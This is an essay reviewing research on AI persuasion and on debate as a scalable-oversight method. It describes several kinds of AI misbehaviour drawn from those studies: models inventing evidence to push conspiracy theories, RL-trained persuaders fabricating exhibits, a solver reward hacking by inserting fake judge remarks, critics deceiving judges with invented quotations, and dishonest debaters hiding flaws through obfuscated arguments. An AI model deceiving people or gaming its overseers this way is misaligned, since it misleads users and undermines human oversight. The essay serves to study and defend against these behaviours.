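Suppose a true claim moves the judge by *a* points on average and a false claim moves the judge by *b* points. If *b* is larger than *a*, selection favours false claims. If they are equal, it favours making more claims, and accuracy falls when the later claims are less reliable. If *b* is smaller than *a*, a true claim is the better choice whenever one is available. A false claim may even backfire if the judge catches it and stops trusting the speaker.

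In the political conversations, a and b seem to have been about equal. In the trials, b was probably larger, because the prosecutor could invent something stronger than anything in the file. El and Zou's results don't fit a general preference for falsehood, since the flagged messages were too rare to explain most of the gains, and one model became more accurate.

The value of b depends largely on what the judge can find out. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss questions about science, logic and probability with an AI assistant. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. They came to follow the assistant 67 per cent of the time if it had a record of right answers, and 21 per cent if it had a record of wrong ones. Without this feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 per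 cent, and the assistant's record made no reliable difference.

Rewarding belief shift is best described as selecting for whatever moves the judge and escapes checking. When the judges are people discussing politics, this is mostly a large number of claims, some of which happen to be false. When the judge has to believe every exhibit, it includes invented exhibits. Checking each claim would remove much of the reward for both kinds of falsehood, but a persuader can also mislead with facts. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), a model restricted to true claims still slightly raised belief in conspiracy theories, apparently by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context.

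## Designing a persuasion study that counts accuracy

A study that scores only belief shift credits a persuader equally for misleading people and for teaching them something true. Researchers can keep the belief ratings and still distinguish the two if they know which side of each question is true.

### Argue both sides and report the truth gap

The simplest change is to randomly assign the system to argue the true side with some participants and the false side with others, then report the truth gap, which is the shift toward true claims minus the shift toward false ones.

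*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), an expanded version of the conspiracy study mentioned above, reports four experiments of this kind with 3,996 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept people who gave a rating between 25 and 75, and a language model then argued either for or against the theory. An automated fact-check classified 91 per cent of the theories as false and 2 per cent as true, so arguing against a theory nearly always meant arguing for the truth.

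The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o. The instructions allowed the model to invent evidence in the first two experiments and required accurate and truthful arguments in the third.

| | Safeguards removed | Standard GPT-4o | Told to use only accurate arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,092 | 814 | 818 |
| Shift toward the truth | 12.1 | 12.9 | 11.0 |
| Shift away from the truth | 13.6 | 11.9 | 4.6 |
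| Truth gap | −1.5 | 1.0 | 6.4 |

The first two gaps have margins of error of about 2.5 points, so neither is distinguishable from zero. The third is clearly positive. The first experiment would have needed about 6,700 participants to get a margin of one point, so detecting a small gap requires a large study.

Studies should report the two shifts alongside the gap, because a system that persuades nobody also has a gap of zero. Here the shifts show that the accuracy instruction worked almost entirely by weakening the case for conspiracies. The shift toward the truth was only 1.9 points smaller than with standard GPT-4o, a difference that could be due to chance. But the researchers recruited each sample separately, and the third was about ten years younger on average, so comparisons between experiments are weaker than those within each one.

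Averages can also hide a difference in how many people change their minds by a large amount. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard the case for it.

In the first experiment, a designer who relied on satisfaction ratings would have preferred the misleading version. Participants gave it 6.15 out of 10 for telling them something new, compared with 5.14 for the other version. They also rated its arguments as stronger (4.11 against 3.84 out of 5), found it more collaborative, and came away with a larger increase in trust in AI. They had picked theories they found partly believable, so a model that argued for the theory was agreeing with them. The ratings of standard GPT-4o followed much the same pattern. But a combined analysis of all four experiments, limited to conversations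 where the model followed its instructions, found slightly higher ratings for the version that argued against conspiracies. The ratings therefore don't reliably show which version misled people.

### Where people start

Costello and colleagues had no control group, because earlier studies of this type had found almost no change in people who discussed something unrelated. A control group is still worth having when the gap between the shifts toward the truth and toward the conspiracy may be small. If belief in a theory would rise by d points without any persuasion, the measured shift toward the conspiracy is d points too high and the shift toward the truth is d points too low, so the gap is wrong by 2d. An upward drift of 0.75 points would account for the whole gap of −1.5.

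*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi et al., 2025) included a control group. Participants took a quiz of ten two-option questions and were paid for right answers. The control group worked alone, while the others chatted with a human or LLM persuader who argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The human persuaders were also paid for succeeding.

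| Persuader | Correct when working alone | Persuader argues for the right answer | Persuader argues for the wrong answer | Truth gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% (+12.2) | 55.1% (−15.1) | −2.9 |
| Paid people | 70.2% | 78.0% (+7.8) | 62.4% (−7.8) | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% (+8.3) | 57.8% (−17.5) | −9.2 |

In raw percentage points, both models seem more persuasive when they argue for falsehoods, but the quiz left more room to lower people's accuracy than to raise it. People who get 70.2 per cent right on their own can gain at most 29.8 points but can lose 70.2. Claude achieved 41 per cent of the possible gain and 22 per cent of the possible loss, and DeepSeek achieved 34 and 23 per cent. By this measure, both models were more persuasive when they argued for the truth. Raw points are still the better measure of harm because they show how many more answers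 people got wrong. A designer can avoid the conflict between the two measures by using questions that people get right about half the time on their own.

Participants' initial confidence also affects how much more persuasive a model is when it argues for the truth. Jones and colleagues pooled the opening and closing conversations of their experiments, in which a model argued against the participant's answer. Among people who were 50 per cent confident, the model persuaded about 1 percentage point more when it argued for the truth than when it argued for a falsehood. At 90 per cent confidence, the advantage was about 17 points, mostly because confident people with correct answers were harder to persuade. Costello and colleagues recruited people who were unsure, among whom the advantage should be smallest. The same models might show a larger advantage with people who held firm, correct views.

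### Report refusals separately

Part of the 6.4-point gap came from GPT-4o not following its instructions. In 14.8 per cent of the conversations where it was told to promote a conspiracy theory using accurate arguments, it did not argue for the theory and often argued against it. Those conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points. The rest must therefore have raised belief by about 7.8 points on average, compared with 4.6 overall.

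Comparing only those remaining conversations with all the conversations on the true side would be unfair, because the model may refuse most often when a theory is weak. The researchers therefore limited both sides to conversations in which the model would also have argued the opposite position. The gap was then 3.1 points, about half the original figure and only just distinguishable from zero. The full gap measures what happens when somebody asks a model to mislead and accepts whatever it does, while the smaller one is closer to what a person could achieve by trying again until the model cooperates.

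Refusals also distort comparisons between models. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine automated persuasion tests on the same fifteen models. Seven models came first in at least one test, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first in two and last in another. The average correlation between the rankings was only 0.25, excluding one unreliable test. Refusals lowered agreement by about a quarter, because a model that declines a manipulative task scores zero however persuasive it could have been. A designer should publish the refusal rate and the score with and without refusals, and avoid treating any one test as a general measure of persuasiveness.

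### Newer models and what people would post

The fourth experiment by Costello and colleagues tested four newer models on 1,272 people. The models had their normal safeguards, but the instructions again allowed them to invent evidence. The table shows the results when the researchers told the models to argue for a conspiracy.

| Model | Change in belief | Argued for the theory | Claims that were false |
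|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 97% | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 94% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 21% | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory instead, so people who talked with it came to believe the conspiracy less. The other three models also moved people a long way when they argued for the truth, by 17.1 points for Claude, 18.5 for Grok and 25.3 for Gemini. Their truth gaps were therefore −6.1, −2.4 and 9.2. Of these three gaps, only Claude's and Gemini's are outside their margins of error, and only slightly.

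Participants also wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. After they heard the case against the theory, the share who would post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. After they heard the case for it, the share who would post in its favour rose by 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, though neither rise was statistically significant. It did not clearly change with Gemini, and fell by 20.8 points with GPT-5.2.

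So the same conversations can show little or no truth gap in what people believe and a large one in what they would say publicly. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful when they might spread something false under their own name. For ethical reasons, no one posted anything, so the study measured only intentions to post. A designer worried about misinformation spreading should measure both beliefs and intentions to post, because a person who keeps a new false belief to themselves may still act on it.

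### Check every claim

Gemini had the largest truth gap of the three models that mostly complied, yet nearly nine in ten of the claims it made in support of conspiracies were false. Measuring the truth gap therefore can't replace checking the system's claims.

To check the claims in their experiments, Costello and colleagues had a small language model split the messages into separate claims and pick out those that were specific, checkable and relevant to the theory, about a dozen per conversation. A model with web search then scored each claim from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted those below 40 as false. When standard GPT-4o argued for conspiracies, 22.8 per cent of its claims were false, compared with 4.5 per cent when it argued against them. The accuracy instruction reduced these figures to 5.9 and 4.0 per cent. Conversations that promoted a conspiracy therefore went from roughly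 three false claims each to fewer than one.

A study should report these results as both a percentage and a number per conversation, next to the belief shift. Otherwise readers can't see whether a system became less accurate as it became more persuasive, as happened in the political experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues. The study should also report its cut-off. Hackenburg and colleagues set theirs at 50, so their error rates are not directly comparable with those of Costello and colleagues.

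The accuracy check should also cover persuaders who defend the true answer, because they can support it with bad evidence. One question used by Jones and colleagues was whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be if shrunk to the same size. GPT-5 sometimes argued for the right answer but gave Mount Everest's scaled height as about 0.15 millimetres instead of 0.04. When defending a true answer, GPT-5 said something false in 4.8 per cent of conversations, compared with 35 per cent for human persuaders.

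### Penalize bad tactics in training

If developers train on belief shift, measuring accuracy afterwards only tells them how much they have lost. Wei and colleagues, whose courtroom prosecutors learned to invent evidence, tried subtracting a penalty from the reward:

r = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1f − 0.3n

As before, μ₃ − μ₀ is the change in the probability of guilt the judge assigns, and f is a small bonus for correct formatting. The new term, n, counts how many of 11 forbidden tactics a second model finds in the prosecutor's arguments. The tactics include false information, misrepresentation, threats and telling the judge what to believe.

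Before the format bonus, a prosecutor who uses three forbidden tactics to raise the probability of guilt from 10 to 96 per cent gains 0.86 but loses 0.90 in penalties, for a reward of −0.04. One who honestly raises it from 10 to 50 per cent earns 0.40. The table shows how much two small models changed over 200 steps of training with the penalty.

| | Forbidden tactics per game | Belief shift |
|---|---|---|
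| Penalty alone, Qwen3-4B | −56.7% | +27.3% |
| Penalty alone, Qwen3-8B | −55.3% | +26.0% |
| Penalty after clean demonstrations, Qwen3-4B | −72.1% | +31.0% |
| Penalty after clean demonstrations, Qwen3-8B | −60.5% | +48.5% |

Before reinforcement learning began, the prosecutors learned to imitate the clean demonstrations, which were 614 sets of arguments by GPT-5.4-mini that contained no forbidden tactics. Demonstrations the small models produced themselves gave little lasting benefit.

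Training with a penalty increased persuasion less than training without one, which had increased the belief shift by about 75 per cent for the smaller model and 130 per cent for the larger one. Some of this loss is intended, since a prosecutor with a weak file shouldn't be able to raise the judge's belief to 96 per cent.

The penalty reduced coercive tactics, such as dictating the verdict, more than it reduced false and distorted evidence. The formula may be partly responsible. It counts each tactic once per game, so inventing six exhibits draws the same penalty as inventing one, and a single invention still raises the score if it moves the judge by more than 30 points. A developer who mainly cares about accuracy could instead penalize every false claim by more than it typically gains.

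Instructions may be enough for a study of a finished model, but they are a poor safeguard during training. Wei and colleagues gave the prosecutors a list of permitted and forbidden tactics, which reduced the forbidden ones by 6.2 per cent for the smaller model and 13.8 per cent for the larger one before reinforcement learning. The effect wore off as training rewarded the models for shifting beliefs. Their written reasoning showed that they could still identify the forbidden tactics, but they used them in their arguments anyway. Training them to detect fabrications didn't help much either, as described earlier. The accuracy instruction probably worked for Costello and colleagues because nobody was training GPT-4o on the results.

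The same Qwen model acted as the judge, applied the penalty and counted the forbidden tactics at the end, so some of the improvement could come from tactics it fails to notice. Human reviewers agreed with most of its verdicts, but they could already see those verdicts, and none of the games they checked came from the end of the penalized training. A different auditor for the final count and some blind human checks would give a more reliable figure.

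### Correct participants afterwards and measure again

A study that assigns persuaders false claims to argue for will leave some participants believing them unless the researchers correct those beliefs. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, every participant whose model had been told to argue for a conspiracy read a notice that the AI might have used false or made-up information. They then had a second conversation, in which GPT-4o rebutted the false claims in the earlier transcript, and rated their belief a third time.

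In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it started. With standard GPT-4o, it fell by 15.4 points and ended 3.2 points below its starting level. One participant began 49 per cent sure that the government sprays chemicals from planes to control behaviour, was 99 per cent sure after the misleading conversation, and was 10 per cent sure after the correction.

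This is encouraging, but the third rating came immediately after the correction, and the false belief could return once people forget the details. Participants had also just learned that the researchers had misled them, and may have given the answer they thought was expected. The experiments didn't test the notice and the rebuttal separately, so it isn't clear whether the notice alone would have been enough. A designer could give some participants only the notice and others both, then contact everyone again a few weeks later.

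The later survey should include beliefs that the conversation didn't cover. In the first experiment, arguing for one conspiracy also slightly raised belief in others, and rebutting specific claims might not undo that. The survey should also check for overcorrection. It is good if belief in a false theory ends up lower than it started, but a person who becomes suspicious of everything the AI mentioned may also reject the true parts.

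### Misleading with true statements

A persuader can pass every fact-check and still mislead by leaving things out. Costello and colleagues looked at the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims in each of the first three experiments. In those conversations, arguments for conspiracies still raised belief by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points.

The economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow showed in 2011 that controlling information can be powerful even when nobody lies and the listener is perfectly rational. In their example, 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses an investigation that flags all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows how the investigation works and still convicts all 60. Real listeners are easier to influence because they usually don't know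 what the persuader left out.

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) used this theory to train models on contested claims, many from debate websites. The reward depended only on how far a simulated listener moved toward the persuader's side, and even a small Llama model became significantly more persuasive. Penalizing false claims would not stop a model from learning to select facts in this way. Wei and colleagues' penalty does not prevent this either, since their permitted tactics include framing and emphasizing only what confirms a person's beliefs.

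A direct penalty for misleading but true statements would be hard to apply. When Jones and colleagues had two people label tactics in the same conversations, they agreed least on misleading statements, scoring 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Only 51 of 3,563 conversations contained misleading statements without any false ones, but these persuaders were allowed to lie and had little reason to avoid false statements. A penalty on false claims alone could push a model toward misleading but true statements, which people and automated checkers find hardest to identify.

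The truth gap helps here because it depends on what people end up believing, however the persuader got them there. In the third experiment, GPT-4o still shifted people 4.6 points toward conspiracies when it had to be accurate. A designer can also show participants the main facts that the persuader omitted and ask for another rating. If participants' beliefs move most of the way back, the persuader was relying on the omission.

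### Questions without an answer key

A designer can't calculate a truth gap for whether a city should cap rents, because the answer depends partly on values. The designer can still have the system argue both sides, check its claims, and test participants on related facts, such as what happened to rents and new construction in cities that tried a cap. If participants become more certain of their opinion but answer the factual questions less accurately, the persuasion has misinformed them, whichever side the system argued.

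A designer could favour one side by asking only the factual questions that suit it. People who disagree about the policy could each propose some of the questions. This only partly solves the problem, because a persuader can leave someone with correct facts and a distorted idea of which ones matter.

### Mistakes by the fact-checker

Automated checkers miss some false claims and flag some true ones, and these mistakes distort the measured error rate most when the true rate is low. Suppose a checker catches 80 per cent of false claims and wrongly flags 5 per cent of true ones. If 25 per cent of a system's claims are false, the checker flags 23.75 per cent of all claims, which is close to the true rate. If 5 per cent are false, it flags 8.75 per cent, and more than half of the flagged claims are true.

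In general, the reported rate is m = es + (1 − e)p, where e is the real share of false claims, s is the share of false claims that the checker catches, and p is the share of true claims that it wrongly flags. Rearranging gives

e = (m − p)/(s − p)

A designer can estimate s and p by having people check a random sample of claims without knowing which side the system was arguing for. The sample has to include claims the checker passed, or nobody will find the false ones it missed. The designer should also sample each side separately, because a checker that relies on web searches may be worse at judging obscure claims, and a system defending a falsehood may make more of them.

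If the checker's verdicts are also used in training, s will probably fall, because the false claims that survive are the ones the checker misses. An estimate of s from before training would then make the system look more accurate than it is, so people need to check a new sample at each stage.

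## Debates decided by non-experts

In the persuasion studies, nobody argued against the persuader. Debate adds a second AI system that earns its reward by beating the first. Geoffrey Irving told Quanta Magazine that debate grew out of his search for ways to break hard questions into easier ones that a language model could answer honestly. Each reply narrows the dispute, ideally until someone with no expertise can settle it.

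### One line of argument

Irving and colleagues illustrate the protocol with two debaters, Alice and Bob, who disagree about where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer to that, Bob wins.

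The debaters leave out nearly everything else about the two places. A debater who switches to a third answer, such as Hawaii, loses. These restrictions keep the debate short, and they make sense only if both sides are good at arguing. Alice could have attacked Bali on any ground. If she chose her strongest objection and it failed, the judge can assume the weaker ones would have failed too.

The debate proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, a debater who lies will usually lose to an opponent who exposes the lie, and training will favour honest answers. The debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so neither has to defend a falsehood. After training, the system can answer without a debate.

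### A judge who can only add and check one number

Irving and colleagues support the claim with an argument from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. One of their examples is counting primes. Suppose the question is how many primes there are below 1,024, and the judge can add and check whether one number is prime, but has no time to check a thousand.

There are 172 primes below 1,024, but Alice says there are 173. The rules require her to say how many are below 512 and how many are above. The true figures are 97 and 75, so if hers add up to 173, at least one must be wrong. Suppose she says 97 and 76. Bob challenges the upper half, Alice has to split that range too, and Bob again challenges a part she has counted wrongly. After ten splits, only one number is left, and the judge checks Alice's claim about it. In total, the judge has done ten additions and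 tested whether one number is prime. For primes below a billion, 30 splits would be enough. If Alice had said 172 and split it correctly each time, Bob would have had no false figure to challenge.

In the general result, a judge with limited time who sees a single proposed answer and its supporting evidence can settle questions in a class called NP. With a debate, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Complexity theorists generally believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP. PSPACE includes perfect play in board games with a limited number of moves.

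The proof assumes that both debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power, and it replaces the human judge with a fixed procedure that never makes a mistake. A human judge would have to understand why one wrong subtotal refutes the whole count, and accept this even if 173 felt right. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion seems true. Alice could open with a falsehood that the judge already believes, and Bob's refutation might depend on a fact that the judge rejects.

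"AI Safety via Debate" describes a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. A classifier acted as the judge and saw only six pixels of each image. It identified 59.4 per cent of the digits when the pixels were random. When an honest and a dishonest debater each named a digit in advance and then took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won on 88.9 per cent of the images. This dropped to 74.4 per cent when the dishonest debater didn't have to commit to a digit. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but couldn't fake them, which makes lying harder than it is in conversation.

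### When debaters get better at winning

Practice can make a debater better both at finding flaws in a false answer and at defending one convincingly. The central claim therefore depends on whether judges become more or less accurate as debaters get better at winning. In most experiments, researchers assign one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one, so judge accuracy is the share of debates that the honest side wins.

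Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge may be able to ask questions. They usually assign the adviser the right answer in half the cases. Consultancy stands in for ordinary training on approval, where no one argues against the system.

A calculation shows why the same training can affect debate and consultancy differently. Suppose the judge starts undecided. A case for the right answer raises the log-odds of the judge choosing correctly by t, and a case for the wrong answer lowers them by f. In a debate, the judge hears both cases and is right with probability 1/(1 + e^−(t − f)). In consultancy, the judge hears only one of them. In the table, training strengthens both cases, but it strengthens the true one more.

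| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the case for the right answer (t) | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Strength of the case for the wrong answer (f) | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Judge accuracy in debate | 62% | 73% |
| Judge accuracy in consultancy | 55% | 54% |
| Error-approval rate in consultancy | 62% | 88% |

Consultancy becomes slightly less accurate because the judge already accepted most right answers and had more room to be misled about wrong ones. Debate becomes more accurate because only the difference between the two cases counts. But if training had also raised f to 3, the judge would have been right only half the time. An opponent therefore doesn't guarantee accuracy, because the honest side has to gain more from practice than the dishonest side does.

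### Recent experiments with human judges

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested 68 judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. In each session, a judge said whether a factual claim was true, talked for three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant, and then answered again. Each condition had 448 sessions. Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent with debate and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent with consultancy.

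The judges mostly followed the consultant. By the published counts, they ended up right in 84 per cent of sessions where the consultant argued for the truth and in 37 per cent of those where it argued for a falsehood. When a consultant argued against a judge's correct first answer, the judge abandoned that answer about half the time.

Debate's advantage in these figures also depends on making the consultant wrong half the time. If the consultant had been right in more than about 70 per cent of sessions and judges had responded to it in the same way, consultancy would have done better than debate. Current assistants are right more often than that on many ordinary questions. The comparison is more informative about questions where nobody knows how reliable the system is, or about a system that has a reason to mislead.

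Debate also made judges' confidence somewhat more realistic than consultancy did. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and what turned out to be true. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 per cent gives 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, so after consultancy they did worse than if they had always answered 50 per cent.

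A later study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), reached a similar but less certain result. In it, Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technical developments, such as mirror life. Each judge saw only one discussion, so they couldn't learn from earlier ones. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent with debate and went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent with consultancy.

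The debate group started below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so some of its gain may have come from people guessing again. The groups' final scores differ by about 9 points, which is only a little over one standard error if the groups had roughly 90 and 80 judges, as the percentages suggest. The study is therefore better evidence that debate helped people correct themselves than that debate works better than consultancy.

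### Judges without the text and judges without the skill

In earlier experiments, researchers usually put the judge at a disadvantage by hiding a text from them. In the set-up Julian Michael describes in his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the debaters have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge hasn't, and software verifies any quotation from it.

In two studies published in 2022 by Alicia Parrish and colleagues, people who had read a long passage wrote arguments for a right and a wrong answer to a question about it. Other people then read the arguments and chose an answer without having read the whole passage. The arguments did not make these readers more accurate, and neither did adding a round of counter-arguments. In the first study, showing readers selected extracts from the passage improved their accuracy.

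Longer debates with certified quotations worked better. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges were right 84 per cent of the time after debates between skilled people, and 74 per cent after consultancy. Debates between copies of GPT-4 had no advantage over consultancy. Akbir Khan and colleagues then got good results with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time with debate, and 60 per cent with neither the text nor a debate. For model judges, the figures were 76 and 48 per cent.

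Khan and colleagues also tested stronger debaters by having models write several arguments and keeping the most persuasive. Judges became more accurate as the debaters became more skilled. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes in its review of this work that judges became less accurate with stronger consultants, because they agreed with them more often whether or not the consultants were right. The table above shows roughly the same pattern.

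The benefit of debate is less clear when the judge can see everything the debaters see. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Zachary Kenton and colleagues used weak models as judges across a range of tasks. Debate usually beat consultancy, but when the debaters had no text hidden from the judge, it didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

The difference probably comes from what a debater can give the judge. A judge who hasn't read a story can learn a missing fact from a certified quotation, which takes no special skill to understand. But when the judge can't follow a mathematical proof, the debater has to explain why a step is wrong, and the judge may not follow the explanation either. Experiments with hidden texts may therefore make debate look more useful than it would be for supervising a system that reasons better than its judge.

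In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied unskilled judges on tasks in code, logic and mathematics. The judge saw the whole problem and a proposed answer. Debate improved on consultancy for three pairs of models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 debating before Opus 4.5, but only when the judge was above a certain ability level. The critic also had to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Debate therefore helped only in a fairly narrow range, where the critic knew something the judge didn't and the judge could still understand it.

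Reading debates did not help every AI judge that Carro and colleagues tested. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent, while that of GPT-5.2 rose from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 started at about the same level as GPT-5.2 but fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, although this fall could be due to chance. A designer therefore can't assume that debates will help every reasonably capable model, or use a result with human judges to justify replacing them with a model.

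Debate may also stop helping as the gap in ability widens. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky et al., 2026) cites a comparison of four games for testing supervision. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in skill, but every method did worse as the supervised system became stronger.

### Training debaters on the verdict

Choosing the most persuasive of several arguments is a mild form of selection. Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael applied a stronger form in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), training models to win debates against copies of themselves. The debates were about stories that the judge, also a model, could see only through quotations. This training made the judge more accurate, but training a consultant to persuade the same kind of judge didn't.

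Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether debate also improves the answers. They trained a Gemini model to solve competition mathematics problems, with a smaller, unchanging Gemini model as the judge. In the debate version, the same model learned to play both a solver, which wrote a solution, and a critic, which argued that the solution was wrong. The judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes for "correct", and the critic's was the remaining share.

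| Source of the solver's reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge who also reads a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

With the judge alone, reward kept rising after the peak while accuracy fell. The solver learned to insert remarks that seemed to come from the judge or the critic, and about 90 per cent of its solutions contained them when training was 30 per cent complete. With a critic, accuracy stayed close to its peak. This stability matters more than the extra two points, because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall.

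The critic also deceived the judge. In early experiments it learned to write very long critiques, which swayed the judge, and it soon won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting critiques to 50–150 words, although they acknowledge that this leaves little room to explain a subtle error. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable and the solutions more accurate, even though the replies were full of bold text, capital letters and accusations.

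The reward mattered more than the instructions. The researchers told some critics to confirm correct solutions, but training made them nitpick like the rest. They also told some solvers to give wrong answers, but training made those solvers ignore the instruction and solve the problems. The rules reward a critic for making any solution look wrong, even a correct one, so the critics' behavior isn't surprising. It counts as deception as defined earlier, because the false accusations became more common by convincing the judge. Kenton and colleagues also cite separate work by Wells and colleagues, where training made the solver more accurate while the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

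Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied how much of the benefit of debate requires a trained critic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each of 28 problems in programming, formal proof and visual reasoning, and the researchers simulated keeping the one a weaker judge preferred. On the programming problems, as the judge chose from larger sets of solutions, its favourite became more convincing but was less often correct. Adding a critic reversed the fall in accuracy. Also selecting the critic's most effective objections made no measurable difference.

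This seems to conflict with preliminary experiments by Kenton and colleagues, where critics that didn't learn were no better than no critic. The amount of selection may explain the difference, though nobody has tested this directly. Choosing the best of at most 20 solutions gives a solver few chances to find ways around a critic that doesn't learn, while a long training run gives it many.

A theoretical result gives another reason not to judge a debate by how well each debater does for itself. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) considers a proposer and a responder that each try to minimize their worst-case losses. In the responder's worst case, the proposer's answer stands in every round whatever the responder does, so a responder that never looks for mistakes does as well as any other by this standard. The paper gives an example in which debaters trained this way make many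 mistakes in total. They make few if each instead minimizes its regret, which is how much worse it does than the best strategy in hindsight.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Even an honest debater who knows a conclusion is false may be unable to say where the argument for it goes wrong. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that this kept happening when people debated physics problems. They call it the obfuscated arguments problem.

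A simple illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A fast test can show that the number isn't prime without finding its factors, which is far harder. The honest debater runs this test and says that the number has factors. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims both that there is no prime factor below X and that there is none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without knowing the factors.

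If the honest debater guesses, the dishonest debater divides the chosen range again. The debate will almost certainly end with a small range that contains no factor, and the judge will find that the dishonest debater was right about that range. In the earlier prime-counting example, Bob could always find the wrong half because the theory gave him unlimited computing power, which the honest debater lacks here.

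Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge for long, because the honest debater could explain that finding factors is much harder than running the test. They worry more about ordinary arguments. To defend an answer, a dishonest debater can choose a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that this claim supports the answer, then defends the claim in the same way. After many repetitions, the argument probably rests on several false claims, and the debater may not know which ones.

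If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, a judge who checks 50 random steps has a 5 per cent chance of finding the mistake. The judge can't just reject long arguments, because honest ones can be long too. Barnes and Christiano wrote out two honest arguments, and each had around 30 claims before it was half finished. A dishonest debater can attack such an argument the same way an honest debater would attack a false one, by saying that there is a mistake somewhere but it's impossible to say where.

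A serious objection to the central claim is that finding a lie can take more work than telling it, even though refuting it may be easy once someone has found it. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can be trusted only for arguments short enough to search or robust enough to survive a few errors, and that many important decisions don't rest on arguments of either kind.

### Making the other side estimate

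One remedy is to require debaters to write out every step of their argument in a form that a person could check, though the judge needs to look at only a few steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives rules of this kind under which the honest side can win with a limited amount of computing. For a large piece of software, the debaters would have to document how and why every part works.

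In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) give the two sides different jobs so that neither has to write out the whole argument. A prover breaks a claim into smaller claims. An estimator assigns each a probability of being true, without having to find the false one. The prover then picks one of these claims and predicts whether its probability is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach one a person can judge. The prover earns points when an estimate is wrong in the direction the prover predicted, and loses points when it is wrong in the other direction.

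Suppose an argument has ten steps, exactly one of which is wrong, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each step a 90 per cent chance of being true. If the prover picks a step and says the estimate is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so its average gain is zero. The estimator can be certain that the argument fails without knowing where, so hiding the mistake no longer helps the prover.

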